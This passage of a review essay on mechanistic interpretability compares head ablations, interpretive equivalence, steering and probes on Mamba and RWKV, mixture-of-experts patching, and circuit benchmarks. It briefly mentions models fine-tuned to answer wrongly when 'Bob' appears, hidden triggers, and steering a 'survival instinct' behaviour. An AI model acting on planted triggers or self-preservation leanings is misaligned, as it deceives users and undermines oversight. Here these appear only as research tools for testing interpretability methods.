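| Induction on random tokens | more than 20, 22, 28 | 2, 6, 6 |
| Facts that the model knows | 135, 36, 4 | 1, 1, 1 |
| Facts that all three models in the family know | 135, 50, 93 | 1, 1, 1 |

Venkatesh concludes that attention type is a better predictor than model size of how concentrated a circuit is. Most frontier models share keys and values in some way, so they might be easier to analyse than researchers assume.

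The main problem is that one ablation removes more heads in Qwen2.5 than in Pythia. Venkatesh ablated heads by zeroing their values. In Pythia, this removes one of the 12, 16 or 32 heads in a layer. In Qwen2.5, several query heads share the same values, so one ablation silences 7 of the 14 query heads in a layer of the smallest model, 6 of 12 in the middle one and 7 of 28 in the largest. In each Qwen2.5 model, the five most important heads for IOI all share the same values, so the list repeats one ablation five times.

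Counting the query heads that fall silent changes the comparison a great deal:

| Task | Pythia 160M, 1.4B, 6.9B | Qwen2.5 0.5B, 1.5B, 7B |
|---|---|---|
| IOI | 5, 2, 3 | 7, 6, 7 |
| Induction on random tokens | more than 20, 22, 28 | up to 14, 36, 42 |
| Facts that the model knows | 135, 36, 4 | 7, 6, 7 |
| Facts that all three models in the family know | 135, 50, 93 | 7, 6, 7 |

The induction figures for Qwen2.5 are upper limits, because two ablations may fall in the same group. On IOI, Qwen2.5 now loses more heads than Pythia before it fails. On induction, the two larger sizes may show no advantage. Only factual recall still shows a large difference, and even there the largest Pythia model needs fewer heads than any Qwen2.5 model on the facts it can recall.

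Treating the shared values in a grouped-query model as a natural unit, and so counting them once, makes sense if the heads in a group do one job together. *Does RoPE Prevent or Degrade Retrieval Heads?* (2026) suggests that they often don't. Retrieval heads find and copy relevant information from a long text. In a Qwen model with seven query heads per group, the paper found that groups with any retrieval heads had 2.1 on average, and only 3.7% of those groups consisted entirely of them. Zeroing a group's values therefore usually disrupts several jobs at once.

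### Whether the damage is specific to the task

In the two larger Qwen2.5 models, the most important heads for both IOI and factual recall are in layer 0, the first layer. The circuits may be concentrated there, but removing much of the first layer's attention might damage almost anything the model does, because later layers all build on its output.

In *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models*, Bair, Xu and colleagues (2026) show why this is a serious possibility. They zeroed heads in Llama and Qwen models and measured the effect on the task of interest and on unrelated tasks. Removing some sets of five heads lowered scores on one ability, such as mathematics, by up to 60% and had little effect on the others. But they also found "universal heads", whose removal severely damaged performance on many unrelated tasks. The important heads in layer 0 of Qwen2.5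 might be of this kind.

As a control, Venkatesh ablated a random head from the middle of the network, which did no damage. This shows that zeroing values isn't always harmful, but it can't distinguish a head that matters specifically for IOI from one that matters for everything. It would be better to ablate a different group in layer 0, or ablate the same group and measure how well the model predicts ordinary text.

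The size of the damage doesn't settle the question either. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, the ablation reduced the logit difference between the right and wrong names from 1.37 to −1.03, so the wrong name ended up with the higher logit. Perhaps the ablation removed the heads that discard the repeated name, while other heads still raised its logit because it occurs twice. General damage to the first layer could also cause this reversal.

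### Other problems with the comparison

The two families also received different prompts for the factual questions. Pythia completed sentences such as "The capital of France is", while Qwen2.5 answered in a question-and-answer format. The largest remaining difference in the results is on these questions. Because the families' training differs as well as their prompts, the result can't be attributed to attention alone. Venkatesh acknowledges that a controlled test would require matched models trained with and without grouped-query attention.

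The smallest Pythia model did worse than chance on the repeated sequences, so it had no working induction circuit to break, and its result is not evidence about concentration.

The paper also contradicts itself in places. In one sentence, Qwen2.5-0.5B needs eight ablations before it fails at factual recall, but in another sentence and the results table it needs only one. The discrepancy affects the paper's claim of a sudden "phase transition" between the 0.5B and 1.5B models. If the table is right, both models fail after one ablation, and the evidence for a transition is mainly that the most important head moves to layer 0. The text also gives Pythia's range across the tasks as 4 to 135 ablations, although its IOI figures start at 2. Finally, the text attributes a 97.2% loss of accuracy to ablating one group in layer 0, but the table's caption attributes it to ablating the whole layer.

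Other studies report very different numbers of heads for induction in multi-head models. *Spectral Probe-Circuits* (2026) selected heads that attended to the right token at least 50 times as strongly as expected, then ablated them together. Pythia-1B and two other models of similar size needed only three or four of these heads for induction on artificial sequences, whereas Venkatesh needed 22 in Pythia-1.4B. In *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026), ablating the five heads with the strongest induction pattern removed only 4.7% of GPT-2 medium's benefit from repeated text and 3.6% of GPT-2 large's, because other heads compensated. In four other models, the top five heads did matter on their own. These counts depend on the model, how researchers choose the heads and how large a drop in performance they require.

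Ablation results can also depend on where the code zeroes a head's output. An attention layer joins the outputs of its heads and multiplies them by a matrix, which mixes them, before adding the result to the residual stream. Zeroing a head's section before the multiplication removes that head, while zeroing the same section afterwards removes a bit of every head's contribution. *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* (2026) compared the two methods on all 144 heads of GPT-2 small and treated only the first as correct.

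Usama and Chang's *Convergence Without Understanding* found that single heads mattered less in the models it labels grouped-query, which seems to contradict the whole pattern. Those labels may be wrong, but the result is probably also partly due to zeroing each head's output separately, which leaves the rest of the group working.

Zeroing one set of shared values is enough to break IOI and factual recall in these Qwen2.5 models, but that doesn't yet show that grouped-query attention gives a model simpler circuits. To test that, researchers would have to disable equal shares of a layer in matched models and check what else breaks.

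### Comparing mechanisms without describing them

All these comparisons start with a mechanism that researchers already understand in one network. Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, ask if researchers can tell whether two networks share a mechanism without first working out what it is. They call this interpretive equivalence.

Sun and Toneva use "interpretation" to mean a simplified algorithm that describes what a network does on some task. Many networks can implement the same interpretation. Sun and Toneva define two interpretations as equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other. This definition avoids comparing a single circuit with a single explanation, which is unreliable when several explanations can fit the same circuit.

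In practice, interpretations may be only approximately equivalent. Let $I_1$ and $I_2$ be the sets of networks that implement interpretations $A_1$ and $A_2$. The distance between the interpretations is

$$d_{\text{interp}}(A_1, A_2) = \max\left(\sup_{x \in I_1} \inf_{y \in I_2} d(x,y),\ \sup_{y \in I_2} \inf_{x \in I_1} d(x,y)\right)$$

To measure the distance from one interpretation to another, we find the gap between each implementation of the first and the closest implementation of the second, then take the largest gap. If this distance is zero, every implementation of the first has an implementation of the second arbitrarily close to it.

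Nobody can list all the implementations, so the test samples them. It needs to know which components of each model don't matter for the task, though not what the others do. It then works as follows:

1. Make several variants of each model by changing the components that don't matter. The variants should all have the same interpretation as the original.
2. Take two variants of the first model and one of the second. Measure how well a linear transformation can turn the activations of one network into those of another.
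3. Record a 1 if the first model's two variants are at least as close to each other as one of them is to the second model's variant, and a 0 otherwise.
4. Do the same with the models' roles swapped, and repeat the whole procedure $n$ times.

If $s$ is the total, the final score, called congruity, is

$$1 - \left|\frac{s}{n} - 1\right|$$

When two models share an interpretation, a variant of the other model should be closer than a variant of the same model about half the time, so $s/n$ and the score are both about 1. In ten rounds, which give 20 comparisons, the score is 0.9 if variants of the same model are closer in 11 comparisons and 0.2 if they are closer in 18.

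### How well the test works

Sun and Toneva first tried the method on networks whose algorithms they knew. The task was to decide whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. They wrote six algorithms for it, four based on sorting and two on counting, and built transformers that implement them. They then generated 100 variants for each algorithm, with different designs and weights.

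Pairs of networks that used the same algorithm scored significantly higher than pairs that used different ones. Networks with two different sorting algorithms scored 0.43 on average, while a network that sorted and one that counted scored 0.01. So the score also reflects broad similarity between algorithms, which is useful but makes an intermediate score hard to interpret.

For IOI, they compared GPT-2 models with Pythia models, using ten variants of each model and 200 sentences. Earlier circuit studies had found that GPT-2 small and medium use the same circuit, while the Pythia models use a different one that stays consistent across sizes. The scores agreed with those findings, averaging 0.73 and 0.92 within the two families and 0.13 between them. However, Pythia-160M scored higher than expected with GPT-2 medium, as did Pythia-410M with GPT-2 small, and the researchers aren't sure why.

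If the test is reliable, it could save researchers a great deal of work. Sun and Toneva suggest that someone who wants to understand how Pythia-2.8B does IOI need only study Pythia-160M. Researchers would still need to know which of the larger model's components don't matter for the task.

But the IOI result is weaker evidence than the result from the artificial networks. Models in the same family share much more than a circuit, including training data and tokenization, and any of these could make their activations more alike. A better test would compare models from different families that use the same algorithm, or models from one family that use different algorithms.

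The score also depends on how the researchers generate variants. If the variants differ too little, two variants of one model will nearly always be closer to each other than to any other model, and the score will be low even when the algorithms match. If the variants differ too much, models with different algorithms can look equivalent.

Sun and Toneva also prove limits on what similar activations can show. In simplified form,

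$$\frac{d_{\text{repr}} - e_1}{L + 1} \;\le\; d_{\text{interp}} \;\le\; d_{\text{repr}} + \kappa_1 + \kappa_2 + e_2$$

Here $d_{\text{repr}}$ is the distance between the two models' activations, and $e_1$ and $e_2$ allow for errors. $L$ measures how strongly a small change in a circuit can affect the activations. $\kappa_1$ and $\kappa_2$ measure how much the implementations of each interpretation can differ from one another.

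The left side means that a large enough difference in activations guarantees different interpretations. The right side is less helpful because very different networks can implement a vague interpretation. Such an interpretation has a large $\kappa$, so similar activations guarantee almost nothing. The proof assumes that the activations reveal the components that matter. Because the test measures distance with linear transformations, it may miss similarities between models that represent the same thing nonlinearly.

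Sun and Toneva ran all their experiments on transformers. To compare a transformer with Mamba, researchers would first need to find the components that don't matter in each. For IOI in Mamba, that means continuing the work Ensign and Garriga-Alonso began. Researchers would also have to choose a level of detail, because the definition of an interpretation depends on one. The two models are equivalent if the interpretation is "associate, then retrieve", but not if it is "store the key at the value". A congruity score alone wouldn't show which of these descriptions they share.

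## Comparing methods on the same part in several architectures

Even if a method explains a circuit in GPT-2 small well, and better than a rival method does, it might not run on Mamba, might give misleading results there, or might work less well than the rival. How strongly success on GPT-2 small suggests success on other architectures depends on which components the method uses and how many other models researchers have tried it on.

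### Steering, lenses and truth probes on recurrent models

In *Does Transformer Interpretability Transfer to RNNs?*, Paulo, Marshall and Belrose (2024) tried three methods developed for transformers on two recurrent neural network (RNN) architectures, Mamba and RWKV. Their cleanest comparison was between Mamba 2.8B and BTLM-3B, a transformer of about the same size trained on the same text. They also compared RWKV-v5 7B with Llama 2 7B.

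One method was steering. The researchers gave each model two-choice questions, such as whether it consents to a change in how it speaks. They recorded the activations at the answer letter, both for answers that show a certain behaviour and for answers that don't. The steering vector for layer $\ell$ is the difference between the averages:

$$v_\ell = \mathbb{E}[h_\ell \mid \text{behaviour}] - \mathbb{E}[h_\ell \mid \text{no behaviour}]$$

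Adding a multiple of $v_\ell$ to the residual stream should make the behaviour more or less likely. Across seven behaviours, the largest change in probability at any layer was 0.15 on Mamba, for survival instinct, and 0.2 on BTLM, for hallucination. Steering therefore had a moderate effect on both models, but the two figures are for different behaviours, so their ratio doesn't measure how steerable Mamba is relative to BTLM. At the larger size, RWKV often responded less than Llama 2 but more regularly.

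In recurrent models, researchers can also steer the hidden state instead of the residual stream. They got RWKV to write a story in French by changing the state just once, before the reply began. Steering both the state and the stream usually worked slightly better than steering either alone, but the combined effect was smaller than the sum of the two separate effects.

A lens shows what a model would predict if it stopped at an earlier layer. The logit lens applies the model's final output step to that layer's residual stream. The tuned lens first passes the stream through a linear correction trained separately for each layer. On Mamba and RWKV, as on transformers, the tuned lens predicted better than the logit lens, and its predictions improved steadily with depth.

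In Mamba's early layers, however, the lens showed the token the model had just read and not a guess at the next one. Mamba's embeddings are tied, which means that the model uses the same vector $e_j$ to read token $j$ in and to compute its logit at the end. Before the layers have added much, the residual stream at token $x$ is close to $e_x$, so the lens gives token $j$ a logit of about

$$e_j \cdot e_x$$

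This is usually largest when $j$ is $x$ itself. A model with separate output vectors $u_j$ has logits of $u_j \cdot e_x$ instead, and training can turn these into a rough guess at the next token. Tying doesn't depend on recurrence, but GPT-2, a transformer, has tied embeddings and the RWKV model in this test doesn't. Someone who compared the two lenses without knowing this might conclude that recurrent models start predicting earlier than transformers.

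The third method was probing for the truth. Paulo and colleagues fine-tuned Mamba and BTLM on eleven tasks to answer correctly if the prompt mentioned Alice and to make systematic errors if it mentioned Bob. They trained probes on easy questions with Alice, then tested them on hard questions with Bob. The score was AUROC, the chance that a probe ranks a true item above a false one, so guessing gives 0.5. On Mamba, all six kinds of probe averaged above 0.7:

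| Probe | Mamba | BTLM |
|---|---|---|
| Difference in means | 0.78 | 0.75 |
| Logistic regression | 0.76 | 0.69 |
| Logistic regression on contrast pairs | 0.76 | 0.71 |
| Linear discriminant analysis | 0.72 | 0.66 |
| Contrast-consistent search | 0.71 | 0.70 |
| Contrastive representation clustering | 0.71 | 0.68 |

The simplest probe, which uses the direction from the average false example to the average true one, performs best on both models, but the order of the other methods changes. Linear discriminant analysis ranks fourth on Mamba and last on BTLM, while contrast-consistent search rises from joint last on Mamba to third on BTLM. The differences between these methods are small compared with the differences between tasks, where scores range from below 0.5 to 0.98, so the lower ranks may be mostly noise.

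Comparing methods on only one architecture can mislead. On the multiplication task, difference in means and logistic regression scored 0.87 and 0.83 respectively on Mamba, but 0.85 and 0.48 on BTLM.

All three methods need only a residual stream or a recurrent state. Paulo and colleagues did not test circuit methods, which depend more on how a network moves information. Ensign and Garriga-Alonso had to adapt these methods to study IOI in Mamba.

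Even the simpler methods would have to change for a diffusion language model. The model makes many passes, so researchers would have to decide in which passes to add a steering vector. A lens would have to predict the token still missing at each unfilled position, and its predictions could differ from one pass to the next.

### Patching a mixture-of-experts model

Mixture-of-experts models keep the residual stream, so most methods run on them without changes. The results are harder to interpret, because a layer's output depends on which experts its router picks:

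$$\text{MoE}(h) = \sum_{i \in S(h)} g_i(h)\,E_i(h)$$

Here $E_i$ is expert $i$, $g_i$ is its weight, and $S(h)$ is the set of experts with the highest router scores. Suppose researchers patch an activation in layer 10, meaning that they replace it with one from another run:

1. The patch changes the residual stream that reaches layer 11.
2. The router in layer 11 reads the changed stream and may pick different experts.
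3. Those experts compute different functions, which changes the stream again.
4. The router in layer 12 reads the result, and so on.

In an ordinary transformer, the later layers apply the same functions to a changed input. Here the functions themselves can change. Let $F_0$ be the model's original score for an answer, $F_{\text{free}}$ the score after the patch, and $F_{\text{fixed}}$ the score after the patch if every later layer has to keep its original experts. Then

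$$F_{\text{free}} - F_0 = \underbrace{(F_{\text{fixed}} - F_0)}_{\text{same experts, new input}} + \underbrace{(F_{\text{free}} - F_{\text{fixed}})}_{\text{change of experts}}$$

An ordinary patching experiment measures only a patch's total effect, including any effect from changing which experts run. Even a tiny patch can have a large effect by switching experts. For example, suppose only one expert runs at a time, and experts A and B have router scores of 1.00 and 0.99. A patch that raises B's score by 0.02 makes B run instead of A. If A would have added 0.5 to the right answer's logit and B subtracts 0.3, the logit falls by 0.8.

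In *Understanding MoE Decisions Beyond Gradients*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) replaced active experts in two or three layers of Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and Gemma 4 26B-A4B, and either let the other layers choose their experts freely or held those experts fixed. With fixed experts, the average size of the effect was 91% of its size when the layers chose freely in Qwen, and 93% in Gemma. A switch of experts can raise or lower the score, so switching may still contribute more than a tenth of some effects.

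Expert switches matter much more for methods that rely on gradients, because a gradient describes smooth changes in the output and a switch makes the output jump. These methods, which include several popular ways of finding circuits, estimate the effects of many interventions without carrying out each one. In Qwen, the average error of a strong gradient-based estimate was 0.055 logits when the routers were free and 0.0002 when they were fixed. Taking four times as many gradient samples made almost no difference.

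Xu and colleagues added an estimate of the switches and cut the error by 60–63% in Qwen and 22–47% in Gemma, depending on the set of questions. For now, their method takes more computation than running the interventions. Still, no test on an ordinary transformer could have revealed this weakness, so a method tested only on ordinary transformers may fail on other architectures.

Researchers comparing architectures should report results with both fixed experts and free routing. Fixing the experts gives the closest equivalent to patching an ordinary transformer, but free routing is how the model really behaves.

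Researchers can also try to separate the two effects in advance. *What MoE Routing Controls* (2026) changes the router scores directly, so a layer uses different experts on the same input. *Polysemantic Experts, Monosemantic Paths* (2026) splits the residual stream into a part that the router can read and a part that it can't. The router scores are $R^\top h$, so a patch that adds $\delta$ leaves them unchanged if

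$$R^\top \delta = 0$$

A router for 128 experts can read at most 128 directions, which leaves many directions for such patches. But this only protects the routing in that layer, because the experts there may turn $\delta$ into something that later routers can read.

The same method can give different kinds of answer in two mixture-of-experts models, even with fixed routing. Lu, Modarressi and colleagues (2026), in *Expert-Aware Causal Tracing of Factual Recall in Sparse MoE Language Models*, studied prompts such as "Virginia State Route 33 is located in". They added noise to the subject, then restored the original output of one layer's experts. In Qwen3-30B, which uses 8 of 128 experts at a time, restoring layer 44 raised the true answer's lead over a false one by 0.90 logits. One expert accounted for about half of this increase, far more than the average for the other active experts.

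Mixtral uses 2 of 8 experts at a time. Restoring its layer 19 had an effect of 0.46 logits, but restoring the most promising expert had an effect of only 0.10, and the other active expert usually had a larger one. Restoring the active pair had a larger effect than restoring random pairs. So the method traced part of the effect to one expert in Qwen3, but only to a pair in Mixtral. Lu and colleagues acknowledge that the two models differ in much more than the number of experts, so the cause is unclear.

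Patching can also seem to transfer information when it only disrupts the model. In *RouteVerify*, Du, Rossi and Hu (2026) tested this in nine mixture-of-experts models, including Nemotron-3 Nano, a hybrid that also has Mamba layers. They inserted activations from one mathematical solution while each model judged whether a step in another solution was correct.

Suppose a model gives a correct step a score of −2 and an incorrect one a score of +2, where positive means "incorrect". A patch that merely disrupts the model might change these scores to −1 and +1. Each score has moved towards the other step's label, so the patch seems to carry information about correctness. To rule this out, Du and colleagues compared a patch from a correct step with one from an incorrect step on the same input. Any general disruption should then largely cancel out.

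With patches to a single layer, the residual stream passed this test in eight of the nine models and the experts' combined output in five. Router scores passed in none, and in only one when the researchers replaced them in every layer. Yet probes could predict correctness from router scores in all eight models the researchers probed, with an AUROC of 0.80 to 0.88. A component can therefore contain information that a probe detects and still fail the patching test. *Routing Divergence Is Not Evidence of Behavioral Influence in Same-Weight MoE Self-Distillation* (2026) makes the related point that a change in which experts run doesn't show that the model's behaviour has changed.

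### Networks with known answers

Researchers need some idea of the right answer to say that one method is better than another. They can get it in four main ways, each of which makes the comparison somewhat less realistic.

| Kind of network | What researchers know | What they give up |
|---|---|---|
| Compiled from a program | The whole algorithm and where each step is | Learned weights |
| Trained to contain a given circuit | Which components carry out each step | A mechanism that the network found by itself |
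| Sparse by design | Which units are active and what each one adds | The usual layout, and so far also scale |
| Fine-tuned to have a planted behaviour | What the model does and when | Knowledge of where the mechanism is |

Tracr compiles programs written in RASP, a small language whose operations correspond to those of a transformer, into transformer weights. Researchers therefore know for certain which algorithm the network implements. But the weights look nothing like those that training produces, and an interpretability method might do well only because the compiled weights are so tidy.

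InterpBench tries to fix this by training new transformers to keep the circuits of compiled ones. During training, interchange interventions check that each component keeps its assigned role, while the weights become more like those of an ordinary network. This training doesn't always work. *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (2026) used it on 30 further candidates and kept only the 8 that passed a check. This selection may favour circuits that are easy to teach, and perhaps easy to find.

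Researchers can count each kind of error a method makes if they know the true circuit, which they don't for ordinary language models. On 16 InterpBench networks, whose circuits are known, *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (2026) found that missed connections made up 72–81% of the errors of three methods. One of them, the gradient-based method EAP-IG, missed an average of 1.65 true connections per network and added 0.54 false ones. However, Miller and colleagues showed with compiled transformers that the correct circuit still depends on the kind of ablation.

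These tools are also specific to transformers. RASP's operations have no direct equivalents in Mamba, so someone would have to design another language and compiler. Training a Mamba model to contain a given circuit seems more feasible, since it only requires components whose activations researchers can swap.

Korznikov and colleagues compared SAEs with transcoders on the Sparse Transformer described earlier, the best example of a network that is sparse by design. The SAE reconstructed an MLP's output from that same output, while the transcoder predicted the output from the MLP's input. The transcoder's features were much closer to the true neurons, with an average cosine similarity of 0.709, compared with 0.465 for the SAE's.

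The transcoder may have an advantage because it has almost the same form as the sparse MLP it imitates. The researchers tested this by changing how many features could be active at once and how the methods selected them, and the transcoder performed better every time. But all the tests used one layer of one five-layer model trained on children's stories, and both methods had exactly as many features as the layer has neurons. In an ordinary model nobody knows the right number of features, so the ranking may not hold there.

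Planted behaviours are the easiest to carry between architectures, because fine-tuning works on all of them. Examples include Casper's hidden triggers and the models trained to make errors when "Bob" appears in the prompt. Paulo and colleagues could plant the same behaviour in Mamba and BTLM without knowing how either model worked. They knew the correct answer to each question, which let them check a probe's accuracy but not whether a proposed circuit was right.

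### The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark

*MIB*, the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, is the most systematic attempt to rank methods on language models. It has two tracks. In circuit localization, a method scores a model's components or connections by their importance for a task. In causal variable localization, the method must find where a model stores the result of one step of a proposed algorithm, such as the carried 1 in addition.

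Both tracks use IOI, two-digit arithmetic, simple multiple-choice questions about colours, and school science questions. The second track adds questions about the country, continent and language of cities. The models are GPT-2 small, Qwen2.5 0.5B, Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B, plus a small model trained in the style of InterpBench to contain a known IOI circuit.

For circuits, the benchmark measures faithfulness at many sizes instead of one. If $f(k)$ is the faithfulness of the circuit that keeps a share $k$ of the connections, the two scores are

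$$\text{CPR} = \int_0^1 f(k)\,dk \qquad\qquad \text{CMD} = \int_0^1 |1 - f(k)|\,dk$$

CPR measures how well circuits do the task, while CMD measures how much their performance differs from the model's, in either direction. Suppose one method finds circuits with a faithfulness of 1.5 at every size, and another finds circuits with a faithfulness of 0.9. The first method has the better CPR (1.5 against 0.9), but the second has the better CMD (0.1 against 0.5).

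EAP-IG did best overall on circuits. Distributed alignment search, which uses a proposed algorithm for the task to learn which directions to examine, did best in the variable track. SAE features did no better than ordinary neurons. No method did well at finding the carried 1 in addition, and the results in Gemma 2 were at chance. The models may not use a carry step, so a low score may not reflect a weakness in the method.

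The table shows some of the results for IOI. The four language-model columns show CMD (0 is best). The last column shows AUROC (1 is best) for finding the true connections in the known circuit.

| Method | GPT-2 | Qwen2.5 | Gemma 2 | Llama 3.1 | Known circuit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EAP-IG | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.04 | 0.00 | 0.71 |
| Exact patching of each connection | 0.02 | 0.49 | not run | not run | 0.28 |
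| Node attribution patching | 0.36 | 0.31 | 0.36 | 0.28 | 0.30 |
| Information flow routes | 0.28 | 0.62 | 0.68 | 0.84 | 0.71 |
| Random scores | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.69 | 0.74 | 0.44 |

Some rankings clearly fail to transfer. Exact patching, which measures the effect of each connection instead of estimating it, is best on GPT-2, poor on Qwen2.5 and worse than random on the network with a known circuit. Information flow routes, which finds components whose output resembles another component's input, beats node attribution patching on GPT-2 but does worse than it on the other three language models. On Llama 3.1 it does worse than random scores, which neither its result on GPT-2 nor its tie with EAP-IG on the known circuit would have reliably predicted.

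Exact patching may have done worse because the researchers ran it on fewer examples, since it is slow. It also tests connections one at a time, which can give very misleading results when a model has backups. *Slaying the Hydra* (Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from GPT-2's IOI circuit. When each group of heads was patched in turn, the backup name movers seemed far more important than the main ones (0.74 against 0.14), because the backups took over whenever the main heads failed. When the method also held other heads in place so that they couldn't compensate, the main name movers scored higher than the backups (1.16 against 0.60).

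Other rankings are more consistent across models. EAP-IG beat node attribution patching on every task and model in the benchmark when measured by CMD, though not always by CPR. This is partly because the scoring counts keeping one component as keeping all its outgoing connections, which makes the node-based circuits large. In Du and colleagues' experiments, patching the residual stream moved the models' judgments more than patching router scores in all 36 comparisons, but it also replaces more of the computation. Such rankings may well transfer to new architectures, though mainly because the test favours one of the methods.

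Small differences between scores mean little. On the multiple-choice task in Qwen2.5, EAP-IG scored 0.14 in the original results and 0.08 on a private test set, and each test set has only 50 questions for that task.

Entries to a 2025 competition based on the benchmark improved on earlier scores, but the best method depended on the measure (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025, *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task*). Even node attribution patching had a better CPR than EAP-IG on the multiple-choice task in Llama 3.1 (1.69 against 1.05). Combining several methods gave the highest CPR on several tasks, including 2.43 for IOI in GPT-2, which means the average circuit preferred the right name more than twice as strongly as the model itself. Filtering out connections with inconsistent effects gave especially good CMD scores. A method that scores whole paths through the network had a CMD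 of 0.02 on GPT-2 and 0.57 on Qwen2.5, similar to exact patching.

In the variable track, nonlinear methods beat distributed alignment search. Arad and colleagues warn that such flexible methods may learn the variable themselves instead of finding it in the model.

In September 2026, *Matryoshka attribution* reported gains of 46% to 343% over the next-best method, depending on the model and benchmark. A month later, Vaidyanathan and colleagues beat its published circuits on CMD but not on CPR, using JuntaLearner, a method that scores groups of components together. JuntaLearner's option of holding other heads in place helped most on a Qwen3 model, so the value of even a single option within a method varies between transformers.

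All of the benchmark's models are transformers. GPT-2 has multi-head attention and the other three language models have grouped-query attention, but they also differ in size, age and training data. Some entries cover only one model. For example, Arora and colleagues tested a new attribution method only on Llama 3.1, though with three random seeds. A method's high rank on this leaderboard is good evidence that it will work well on similar transformers, but very weak evidence that it will on Mamba.

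### How an average hides a reversal

Leaderboards invite people to average the scores, which can hide the case that matters most. The numbers below are invented, and higher is better:

| | Transformer | Mixture of experts | Mamba | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Method A | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.70 |
| Method B | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.55 | 0.65 |
| A minus B | +0.20 | +0.10 | −0.15 | +0.05 |

Method A wins on average, but method B is the better choice for studying Mamba. The average also depends on which models the benchmark includes. If it included a second Mamba-like model with the same scores as Mamba, the methods would tie at 0.625, and with a third, B would win by 0.61 to 0.58.

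The reversal could still be an accident of one training run. Suppose scores vary between runs with a standard deviation of 0.1. If researchers average $n$ independent runs for each method, the standard error of the difference is

$$0.1\sqrt{\frac{2}{n}}$$

With three runs, the standard error of the difference is 0.08, so a gap of 0.15 is less than two standard errors. With five runs, the standard error falls to 0.06, and the same gap is about 2.4 standard errors. Testing both methods on the same trained networks usually reduces the standard error further, because some of the variation cancels out.

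### A minimal test

A fair comparison of two methods doesn't require a full explanation of any network, but it does require more than one leaderboard. A reasonable minimum for two circuit-finding methods would be:

- **Parts:** Use two tasks that every model can learn. One could be associative recall, where interventions have already traced the same two steps in attention models and Mamba. The other could be a planted exception, such as a trigger token that makes the model return the wrong value. Include a variant of each task, since circuits sometimes fail on variants even within one model.
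- **Architectures:** Train an ordinary transformer, a mixture-of-experts model and a Mamba model of similar size on the same data with the same tokens.
- **Seeds:** Train each architecture five times, and run both methods on all fifteen models.
- **Controls:** Replace activations with themselves, which should change nothing, and with random changes of the same size. Compare each circuit with random circuits, and run both methods on untrained networks. In the mixture-of-experts models, patch with experts both fixed and free.
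- **Tuning:** Give each method the same amount of tuning on each architecture. Otherwise a method that researchers have refined on transformers for years has a head start there.

Researchers should compare methods within each architecture rather than one method's raw scores across architectures. Keeping 5% of a transformer's connections isn't the same as keeping 5% of Mamba's, because the two have different kinds of connections. Researchers should also decide in advance what would count as a reversal in the methods' ranking.

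Comparing two methods, A and B, on three architectures can show that their ranking changes between architectures, but not that one method is better in general. If each architecture were equally likely to favour either method, A would win on all three one time in eight. With five architectures, the chance of A winning on all of them falls to one in 32.

Testing two methods on two tasks in fifteen models takes 60 runs, before any variants or controls. This is feasible for two-layer models like those in the associative recall study. For models with billions of parameters, researchers usually have to use whatever developers have released, often one training run per design. They can then show that a ranking differs between two models, but not that the architecture causes the difference.

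## What an explained part leaves out

Researchers can explain part of a network correctly and still misjudge how much it matters, because the rest of the network may behave differently when they remove that part. They can also miss a mechanism entirely, as researchers missed Mamba's convolution when they looked only between the layers. Both problems are worse for claims that a model is safe, because those claims also cover everything the explanation leaves out.

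### Backup heads and self-repair

To check for name-mover heads they had missed in GPT-2 small, Wang and colleagues removed all the known ones at once. The model still solved IOI, and its logit difference fell by only 5%. Eight other heads had taken over copying the right name. In the intact model, only four of these closely resemble name movers, while two copy both names equally and two mostly copy the subject. Anyone who judged the name movers by the damage from removing them would have concluded that they barely matter.

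Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, measured this effect on ordinary text. They compared the change in the right token's logit after an ablation with the change in what the head itself adds to that logit, its direct effect (DE):

$$\text{self-repair} = \Delta\text{logit} - \Delta\text{DE}$$

If a head adds 0.5 to a logit and removing the head lowers the logit by only 0.2, the rest of the model has made up the other 0.3. Pythia-1B partly compensated for the loss of many of its heads. The amount of compensation varied greatly from token to token, and sometimes the prediction improved when a head was removed.

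Some of the repair happens without any other component changing its output. Before a transformer computes its logits, it divides the residual stream by a measure of the stream's size. Removing a head tends to shrink the stream, so the division leaves everything else larger. If $S$ and $S'$ are the sizes before and after the ablation, and no other component reacts, then

$$\Delta\text{logit} = \left(\frac{S}{S'} - 1\right)\text{logit} + \frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta\text{DE}$$

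If an ablation removes a direct effect of 0.5 from a logit of 10, and rescaling multiplies the remainder by 1.02, the logit falls by 0.31 instead of 0.5. Rushing and Nanda attribute perhaps 30% of self-repair to this rescaling. Its effect also depends on the type of ablation. On the tokens where one head in Pythia-160M mattered most, rescaling strengthened the remaining logits 91% of the time when they replaced the head's output with its output on another text, and every time when they replaced it with zeros.

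*The Hydra Effect* (2023) reports that layers compensate for one another even in models trained without dropout, a technique that randomly switches off parts of a network during training. Wang and colleagues had suspected that backups come from dropout.

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that many apparent backups don't switch on at all. They gradually changed an important component's activation from its normal value ($\lambda = 1$) to its value on an opposite input ($\lambda = -1$), such as a false statement instead of a true one. The contribution of a later component $r$ then roughly followed a straight line:

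$$E_r(\lambda) = \text{own}_r + \gamma_r\lambda$$

Suppose $\text{own}_r$ is 0.5 and $\gamma_r$ is −1.5. The component contributes −1 in the normal model and +0.5 at $\lambda = 0$, where the signal is gone. Its contribution rises because it was counteracting the signal, and that effect disappears when the signal does, though it looks as if the component has only now started to help.

Ahmad and colleagues tested 81 neurons and other directions in four models that judged whether statements were true. They found a reliable slope for 68 of them; 52 opposed the signal and 16 passed it on. In GPT-2 small's IOI circuit, seven of the ten heads they could test fit a line, and all seven opposed the signal. The proportions may not hold elsewhere, because the team selected directions that write words for truth or falsehood. But if they are right about the mechanism, a circuit that omits the opposing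 components is incomplete even before any ablation.

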